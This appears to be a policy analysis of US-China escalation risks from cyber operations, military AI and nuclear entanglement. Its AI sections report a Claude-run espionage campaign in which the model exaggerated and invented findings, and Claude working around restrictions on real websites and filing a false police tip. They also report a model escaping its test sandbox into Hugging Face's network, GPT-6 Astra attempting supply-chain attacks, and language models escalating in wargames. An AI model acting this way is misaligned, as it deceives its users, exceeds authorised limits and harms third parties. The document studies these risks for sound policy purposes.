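Contractors make it harder to tell whom a hacker was working for. When US prosecutors charged employees of the Chinese company i-Soon in March 2025, they said it had billed Chinese security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They said the company carried out some intrusions at an agency's request and others on its own initiative, looking for a buyer afterward. In October 2026 the NSA joined the FBI and others in an advisory about "Chinese Government-linked" hackers, a label broad enough to cover an intelligence officer, a hired company and perhaps a company that had not yet found a buyer.

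Some hackers plant false evidence. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, an attack disabled the organisers' website and wireless network. Part of the code closely matched the work of North Korean hackers, and a North Korean delegation was in the stadium. About a month later, the security firm Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the match. The United States eventually charged Russian military officers over the attack. Investigators tend to uncover false flags, but in a military crisis leaders may have to decide how to respond before they do.

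### Intrusions run by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

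The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so investigators had little distinctive code to compare with earlier cases. Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions to Claude, far better evidence than most victims get, but still needed ten days to map the operation. It published no technical evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

Claude also misled the hackers using it, often by exaggerating its findings and sometimes by inventing them. For instance, it reported stolen passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check everything, which slowed them down. A military command that relied on such reports could enter a crisis believing it had access to hundreds of enemy networks when it had far fewer.

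Newer AI models are much better at breaking into computer networks. The table compares test results from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and from its earlier post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

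| Model | Simulated company network | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, hardened | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy, hardened | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, hardened | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed on the easier network, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Zero Energy took five months to build, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Nobody had deliberately left a way in, but both Astra models found one without human help. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching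 and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders should be harder to break into, though many companies are less secure than Zero Energy.

The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, found a similar jump in a separate test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

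These results weaken an old rule of thumb in attribution, that a patient and skilful intrusion into a well-defended network is probably the work of a state. If such an intrusion costs only a few hundred dollars, many more people could be responsible. According to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since November does about as well on three new cyber ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, although neither finished the hardest one. When hackers run such a model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of what they asked it to do.

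So far, most AI-assisted attackers have fallen short of the test results. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reports a clear increase in such attacks since September but says that none of the weaknesses involved were new. State use is harder to judge. *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) mentions, in a single sentence, reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor that argues for more spending on AI for cyber operations.

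### The encryption findings of December 2026

Even a network with no intruders depends on encryption, which relies partly on mathematics that nobody has proved secure. Some widely used methods depend on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to give a known number. People trust these methods because decades of attempts to break them have failed.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working independently of each other, had discovered flaws in certain encryption methods used across the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The US government adopted those standards to resist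 future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to them by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

American officials had given mixed signals three days earlier. In a joint statement, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, in a separate notice quoted by The Rupture Brief (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be right if the weaknesses are hard to exploit today but matter for secrets that must last for decades. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026). Experts quoted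 in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because nobody has named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and it has learned of weaknesses that Chinese officials may not know about. China has its own encryption standards, but SM2, one of the main ones, uses elliptic curves, as does much Western encryption. Chinese officials cannot tell from the public statements whether SM2 is affected. If they assume the worst, they may believe that Washington can read their messages in a crisis. American officials could make the opposite mistake and assume that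 China has found nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could also find weaknesses. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same ones.

According to a summary on Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

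### AI agents that act without orders

Someone intended each of the intrusions described so far. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a different kind of case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and ordinary work inside the company, Claude had taken actions nobody intended on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

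In one July case, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a Business Times report describe the incident and the police complaint that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was "unacceptable".

Other laboratories have had worse accidents. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, as well as Anthropic, reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In July, a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Booz Allen.

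Better training may reduce the problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits more reliably than its predecessor. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests still found violations, including attempted attacks on the people who maintain open-source software. These agents perform so many tasks that even a very low failure rate would produce some accidents.

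If an agent like this got into a Chinese ministry, investigators there would find a fast and capable intruder working from an American data centre. It would have no obvious criminal motive, since it hadn't asked for money. They might trace it to a company that tests its models' hacking skills and shares some results with the NSA. The US government boasts of an "unprecedented level of partnership and collaboration" with such companies. An official in Beijing would have good reason to suspect a state operation and to doubt any American explanation that the AI had acted on its own.

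American officials would probably be just as sceptical of a Chinese company. They already suspect that private firms in China serve the army, and Chinese hacking contractors have given them reason to.

Attribution usually looks for the person who gave the order, so it works badly for accidents. The best evidence of an accident would be the logs of the company involved, which it may not want to show to a foreign government. The company may also not know yet that anything has happened. If it takes two months to notice, Washington cannot warn Beijing on the first day, however good their communication channel is.

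### Overconfidence and the hunt for an enemy

A government that trusts its defences too much may take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. Zero Energy's designers followed many of the recommended practices, had expert reviewers and expected the network to hold for much longer than it did. Real officials have similar reasons to think their own networks are sound, and an audit that finds no problems will make them more confident.

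Officials can also make the opposite mistake and take an accident for an attack. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. China was largely unaffected because few organisations there used the product. The company explained the cause within hours. During a blockade of Taiwan, an outage that disrupted American airlines but not Chinese ones would have looked very much like an attack.

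Officials who overestimate the reliability of their systems can also mistake accidental failures for attacks, because they find it hard to believe that a system broke on its own. Accurate records of how often routine maintenance goes wrong would help with both mistakes by giving officials a realistic idea of how fragile their networks are in peacetime.

### Whether AI will favour defenders

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own source code for flaws before they release a product, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. Attackers need a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a speech that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the maintainers of Linux had patched more than a thousand in one month. He also warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’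 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

AI could also make it less work to prove that software is correct. In 2009 researchers finished a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, which is far too slow for most software. AI models now write long proofs that computers can check, so the effort required may fall a great deal. Such a proof would rule out whole classes of flaws, but only if the hardware works and the specification describes the right behavior.

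The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September 2026 that attackers will gain more from AI than defenders for now. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the break-in works, but a defender's AI does not. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive change can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so people have to approve each step. Martin noted that software makers had issued record numbers of fixes by then without a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC reported a clear increase in November, which suggests that the earlier calm was partly due to a delay.

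Defenders may well come out ahead in new and well-maintained software, but a water utility can't patch 20-year-old equipment if no fixes exist for it. Countries will also benefit unevenly. The leading American companies don't offer their models in China, so American defenders may get the best tools first. China's networks could then become more exposed just as Beijing loses access to American ones.

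Fixing software vulnerabilities faster improves security over time, but it also adds to the pressure on both governments to use secret access to computer systems early in a crisis, before an update removes it.

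## Military AI, decision speed and nuclear command

AI may add to the pressure to act early in a crisis by shortening the time between spotting a target and striking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that during the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly got targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

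The uses of AI that matter most for escalation affect what commanders believe is happening or how long they have to check. Sensor fusion combines radar, satellite images and intercepted signals into one picture of the battlefield. Target-recognition software finds objects in that picture, such as a missile launcher under a net, and recommends which to strike. Autonomous aircraft and boats travel, and may fire, without anyone steering them. Decision-support software drafts plans or estimates what the enemy will do next. The Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the war against Iran, does much of this work. Before that war, 20 people in an army corps used it to match a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

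### Intelligentized warfare and its American counterpart

The Chinese armed forces use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war that uses AI throughout sensing, planning, command and weapons. In Chinese doctrine it follows mechanized warfare, which relied on engines and armour, and informatized warfare, which relies on networks. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as "on the horizon".

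Chinese officers write about military AI largely as a contest over who can understand a battle and decide faster. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the army's engineering university, wrote in a leading military journal in 2026 that algorithms should draw up the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time (Sizov 2026, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*). Other researchers in the same journal gave people a larger role, with algorithms helping commanders process information and plan. That July, Xi called for wider military use of AI and uncrewed systems.

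PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, has both promoted AI in command and warned of its risks. In July, its article *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* (2026) argued that the age of AI requires a command system suited to it. In December, *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (2026) urged officers who benefit from AI's efficiency to watch for its risks too. PLA Daily has long maintained that AI can't replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suspects that the newspaper may no longer be able to hold that position.

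China's army may have an extra motive to adopt software that drafts plans. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its leaders have complained for about a decade that some commanders can't judge a situation or make decisions.

The closest American counterpart is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of every service. The Pentagon published a strategy for it in 2022. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises its stages as "sense", "make sense" and "act", with AI used mostly in the second, to sort information for commanders. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications into the plan. This may only mean that nuclear and conventional networks should exchange data reliably, but a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that interfering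 with one would affect the other.

In 2023 the Pentagon also announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. The two armed forces want similar capabilities, and each can cite the other's plans as a reason to move faster. It is less clear how much of this technology works. The Iran war provided some evidence about American systems, while the public evidence about Chinese ones consists mostly of articles, exhibitions and contracts.

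### When machines respond before people can consult

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for an out-of-print textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and the real book reached that price before anyone stepped in.

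Military systems could get into a similar loop if each side's rules called for a response slightly stronger than the last provocation. If each response is *r* times as strong as the one before, an initial act of size *x* leads after *n* rounds to one of size *x* times *r*ⁿ. The exchange grows if *r* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Speed doesn't change which of these happens, but it does change how long people have to notice. The booksellers' programs adjusted prices about once a day. Two systems that responded once a second would get through 52 rounds in under a minute, leaving far too little time for a call between capitals.

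Financial markets can pause trading as a partial remedy for fast automated reactions. When automated trading contributed to a sharp fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices steadied soon afterwards. The exchange could impose a pause because everyone there traded under its rules, whereas nobody has that authority over the American and Chinese navies in the South China Sea.

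There is little evidence about how automation affects escalation between armed forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a single wargame, set in East Asia, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Armed forces have mostly used fully automatic fire for defence, such as shooting down a missile seconds before it hits a ship. Such systems are much less likely to set off escalation than systems that choose targets on enemy territory.

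### Whether anyone gave the order

If a crewed warship opens fire, the other government will usually assume that somebody aboard decided to. An attack by an autonomous boat has more possible explanations. Its government may have ordered the attack, a local commander may have set its rules too loosely, the software may have mistaken a fishing boat for a warship, or somebody may have hacked it. As with a cyber intrusion, the crew under fire may be unable to tell these apart, and at first the government that owns the boat might not know the cause either.

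A 2022 incident that did not involve AI gives some idea of how an accidental launch between nuclear powers could unfold. On 9 March, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Five months later it dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The missile carried no warhead, nobody died, and the two countries were not in a crisis.

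A government that deliberately sends an autonomous boat to ram a rival's ship can falsely blame the software. A rule holding each government responsible for whatever its machines do would reduce the incentive to lie, but it would also make real accidents harder to forgive.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, after their systems misidentified the jets as missiles. Crews can also wrongly distrust a system. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected its combat system's correct identification.

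In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how often 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries, including China, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time.

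The result is encouraging about training and suggests that distrust may be the more common error. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for this. However, a bonus-point exercise for students is very different from a command post under attack, and the experiment included no Chinese officers.

Kahn and colleagues also cite research that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate, presumably because people stop checking. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system is wrong about 10% of its targets and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of targets are struck by mistake. A better version is wrong about only 1%, but its operators catch only a tenth of the errors, so the share struck by mistake still falls, to 0.9%. But if the new version is also fast enough to handle 1,000 targets a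 day instead of 10, mistaken strikes rise from one every five days to nine a day. In a limited clash between nuclear powers, the number of mistaken strikes may matter more than the error rate.

### How nuclear and conventional systems become entangled

Mistakes of this kind are most dangerous when they involve nuclear forces. Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, networks or command systems, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The Carnegie Endowment's definition of entanglement also covers missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear ones.

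Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, explained how non-nuclear attacks on early-warning satellites could turn a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia into a nuclear one. American early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches, whether the missiles are nuclear or conventional. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing might disable some of these satellites only to help its conventional missiles get past American defences. Washington would lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack and might conclude that one was coming. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". American policy at the time explicitly left open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on these systems.

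Acton also described a "damage-limitation window". A government that is losing its sensors may soon be unable to find or intercept enemy missiles. It might therefore feel pressure to attack those missiles while it still can, even if it doesn't think a nuclear strike is imminent.

China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American commanders would want to destroy the conventionally armed missiles early in a war because they threaten ships and bases. But the strikes might also destroy nuclear-armed ones, which could lead Beijing to believe that Washington was trying to disarm it.

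### How spying could look like preparation for a nuclear strike

Acton (2020) extended the argument to computer networks in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. During a standoff, American hackers might enter a Chinese command network only to watch for signs that China is preparing to use nuclear weapons. Their purpose would be defensive, and satellites do similar monitoring.

A government rarely learns what a rival's satellites have detected, but if Chinese engineers find the hackers, they know that at least one of their defences has failed. As with other intrusions, they can't be sure the hackers only want to watch. Copied files showing the positions of mobile launchers would also help an attacker find them. Beijing might respond by moving the launchers and raising their alert level. American satellites would detect this, and Washington could mistake it for preparation to fire, even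 though neither side had planned an attack.

China could draw the same conclusion from malicious code that spread from an ordinary military network or that a third country planted. Operators might also blame hackers for the failure of an ageing component, particularly if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. Acton points out that a government that doubts its ability to detect a cyberattack can reasonably suspect one even when nothing looks wrong. He quotes Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found an "acute awareness" among Chinese analysts of possible weaknesses in China's nuclear command system.

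A cyberattack on nuclear command systems probably isn't very feasible, but the fear of one doesn't depend on its feasibility. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best delay a nuclear launch, because nuclear powers tend to have several ways of sending an order. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to these systems and secretly controlling them "cannot be overstated", but that trying still risks confusion and miscalculation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that networks with a few central hubs can give an attacker a reason to escalate deliberately, while complex, entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely. Plans such as JADC2, which connect more systems, could therefore add to the risk of inadvertent escalation.

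Some analysts think the danger is exaggerated. Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa questioned theories of entanglement in a brief for the Atlantic Council (2021). Armed forces have used nuclear-capable bombers and missiles in many conventional wars without provoking a nuclear strike. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and hit Russian nuclear-capable bombers a year later, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. These cases count against the idea that such attacks automatically set off nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow, whereas the United States and China would each have to consider that possibility in a war with the other.

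### The Hacking Nuclear Stability wargames

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how people might handle such cyber threats in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They ran 115 games with 580 players, including officers, officials, academics and business people, about 71% American. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. In a second, more serious scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Each team chose from a list of 16 actions and wrote a plan.

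The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that they had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system that would probably stop the enemy from launching, though for an uncertain length of time. They told some teams that the enemy had similar access to their own system.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the enemy's system | 41% | 21% |
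| Access, and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| Only a weakness of its own | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

In the first scenario, most players who had a weakness in their own system and no access to the enemy's said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, since their own might not work. Many theorists had expected frightened teams to strike first, before they lost the ability to. Teams that could attack the enemy's system were bolder. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with access and no weakness used that access, as did 92% of those with both. Just over 30% of the teams without access included such an attack in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and only four of them would have done so without a cyberattack. The handouts described a team's access to the enemy's system and the enemy's access to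 its own with nearly the same uncertainty, but players tended to trust their own weapon more than they feared the enemy's.

Some weaker teams handed launch authority to lower commanders or to machines to make sure they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons even to a successful attack on the command system. Under orders like those, malicious code that spread by accident could start a nuclear war.

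Each group had few teams. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, 21% is about six. They also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, so that finding no effect would be meaningful. The findings on nuclear use are therefore much less certain than the finding that players were eager to use the cyber weapon.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put several language models in charge of invented nations in a simulation. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but the study led to much of the later work.

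*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with AI models in a fictional crisis set in 2026. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president as a US aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to decide how to react to Beijing's response. The researchers also had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

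The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions roughly as often as the experts did. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on 9. Before the misfire, the models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. The simulated advisers agreed with one another far too easily, and whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The experts' judgment was also flawed, in that telling them the weapon was accurate, or its crew well trained, had no measurable effect on their decisions.

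In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The two sides moved simultaneously, each announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one for use on or near a battlefield). The models never chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

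GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 125 is a nuclear signal and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest moves was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. The storylines also differed, so Payne couldn't entirely separate their effect from that of the deadlines.

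He also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that leader. This happened at least once in 86% of the games, and the opponent had no way to tell an accident from a deliberate act. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose what it described as strictly limited strikes, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, had less alarming results. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. When given the same crisis five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. They also recommended nuclear threats or strikes three times as often when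 advising North Korea as when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies.

The contrast between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks because Payne counted games, each with about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The remaining difference probably arises because Payne's models played to win against an opponent that retaliated, while those in the benchmark answered one question at a time.

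Small changes to the set-up can greatly affect how readily a language model escalates in a simulated crisis. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of a crisis and asked them for the tenth move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame, which is reassuring if the people who install such software know about them.

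### What simulated crises show about governments

None of these experiments gives the probability that Washington or Beijing would use nuclear weapons. Players know that nobody will die, while real leaders know their rivals and have to consider their allies, their own survival and what happens afterwards. The teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* had no opponent, since they wrote plans for a scenario that unfolded the same way whatever they did. Few of the players in these studies are likely to have resembled members of China's Central Military Commission.

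The research method also affects findings about escalation. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares results from a survey and a wargame that tested whether nuclear weapons tailored for limited use make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was smaller in the wargame.

Games with human players are better for testing whether a theory describes how people behave. After the 115 games in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, it looks doubtful that a vulnerable government would be the one tempted to strike first, though this had seemed almost obvious. Overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons now looks like a more serious concern. Historical cases can't settle the matter because there are hardly any, and governments keep the relevant details secret.

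Tests of language models show only how the models behave, so they matter to the extent that staff officers use the models to draft options. The United States and China have both said that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but an officer could still pass on a model's recommendation without knowing that it might have been different a minute later. The officer could easily discover this by running the same question many times, though few people under pressure would think to do it.

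### The case that AI and uncrewed systems slow escalation

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Better software might have detected the error. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimists' argument that AI could check far more data in the time available, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. The main difficulty is that there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to train such a system on, so its designers would have to rely on simulations and test launches.

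Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software assesses a warning in one minute instead of five, a president has four more minutes to question it. But armed forces may prefer to use the time saved to strike sooner, and each side will worry that the other is doing so.

The evidence about uncrewed vehicles is stronger because it includes real incidents. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people was not "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". China's navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines in December 2016 and returned it five days later. By contrast, when a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with a crewed American spy plane in 2001, China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. Players in Erik Lin-Greenberg's experiments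 in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) also responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

Governments may also take more risks with drones because they have less to lose. If an incident involving a drone were only a fifth as likely to escalate, but there were ten times as many incidents, the overall risk would double. These cases also involved the loss of a machine but no deaths. A government whose sailors were killed in an attack by an autonomous boat would probably be much less forgiving.

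## Military hotlines and crisis talks

If an autonomous boat killed American or Chinese sailors, officials in Washington and Beijing would have to speak within hours. The two governments have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and have since added several military channels. In the worst crises so far, American officials made most of the calls, and Chinese officials often didn't answer.

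### The channels and who answers them

| Channel | Began | Who takes part | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | 1998 | The two presidents | Anything |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | 1998 | Naval and air officers | Safety at sea and in the air, at scheduled meetings |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Defence chiefs and senior commanders | Any military matter |
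| Two memoranda | 2014 | Defence ministries, ships' crews and pilots | Notice of major military activities, and conduct when ships or aircraft meet |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | 2020 | Mid-level defence officials | How to prevent a crisis and communicate during one |

Only the leaders' line and the Defense Telephone Link are telephone lines, and calls on both have to be arranged in advance. One side requests a call, the other agrees to a time, and interpreters join. Either government can avoid a call by leaving the request unanswered.

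The MMCA is an agreement to hold meetings and set no rules for captains or pilots. Those rules came in the second of the 2014 memoranda, which calls for them to keep a safe distance, state their actions by radio and avoid mock attacks. It first covered ships, and the governments added rules for aircraft in 2015. The first memorandum encourages each side to notify the other of new defence policies and large exercises, and a 2015 annex describes how to use the telephone link in a military crisis. Neither memorandum is legally binding.

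### Belgrade and Hainan

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said the CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but had picked the wrong building. President Bill Clinton tried to phone his Chinese counterpart, Jiang Zemin, to apologise, but Jiang didn't take the call until 14 May. Jiang had spoken by phone to Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, on 10 May, so the delay was not due to a technical problem.

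Clinton apologised in public while he waited. In June he sent a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, to Beijing to explain the mistake. Chinese officials rejected the explanation, and many people in China still think the bombing was deliberate. An earlier call might have calmed the crowds outside the US embassy in Beijing, but it probably wouldn't have changed anyone's mind about the cause. China also suspended military contacts until the following January.

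Two years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane off Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot and leaving the EP-3's crew in Chinese custody. American officials phoned their Chinese contacts and got no answer. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, first met an assistant foreign minister that evening, about 12 hours after the collision. President George W. Bush did not phone Jiang during the 11-day standoff.

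Prueher and Chinese diplomats settled the matter in face-to-face talks, agreeing on a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without permission. The wording allowed Beijing to present the letter as an apology and Washington to say it had admitted no fault. The MMCA had been in force for three years, and the Pentagon had complained about dangerous Chinese interceptions as recently as December 2000. Officers from both sides held a special MMCA meeting about the collision that September, long after the crew had returned home.

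### August 2022 and the balloon

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August, while firing missiles into the sea around the island, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual policy talks between the two defence ministries, and the MMCA meetings. It didn't formally cut the Defense Telephone Link, but Politico reported that China had not answered calls from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the top American general, Mark Milley.

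The two governments could still communicate through their embassies, and the White House had already called in the Chinese ambassador to protest. Washington also signaled restraint without direct talks by announcing that it had postponed a test of a long-range nuclear missile. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin did not meet his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, until 22 November in Cambodia, a week after presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in Bali.

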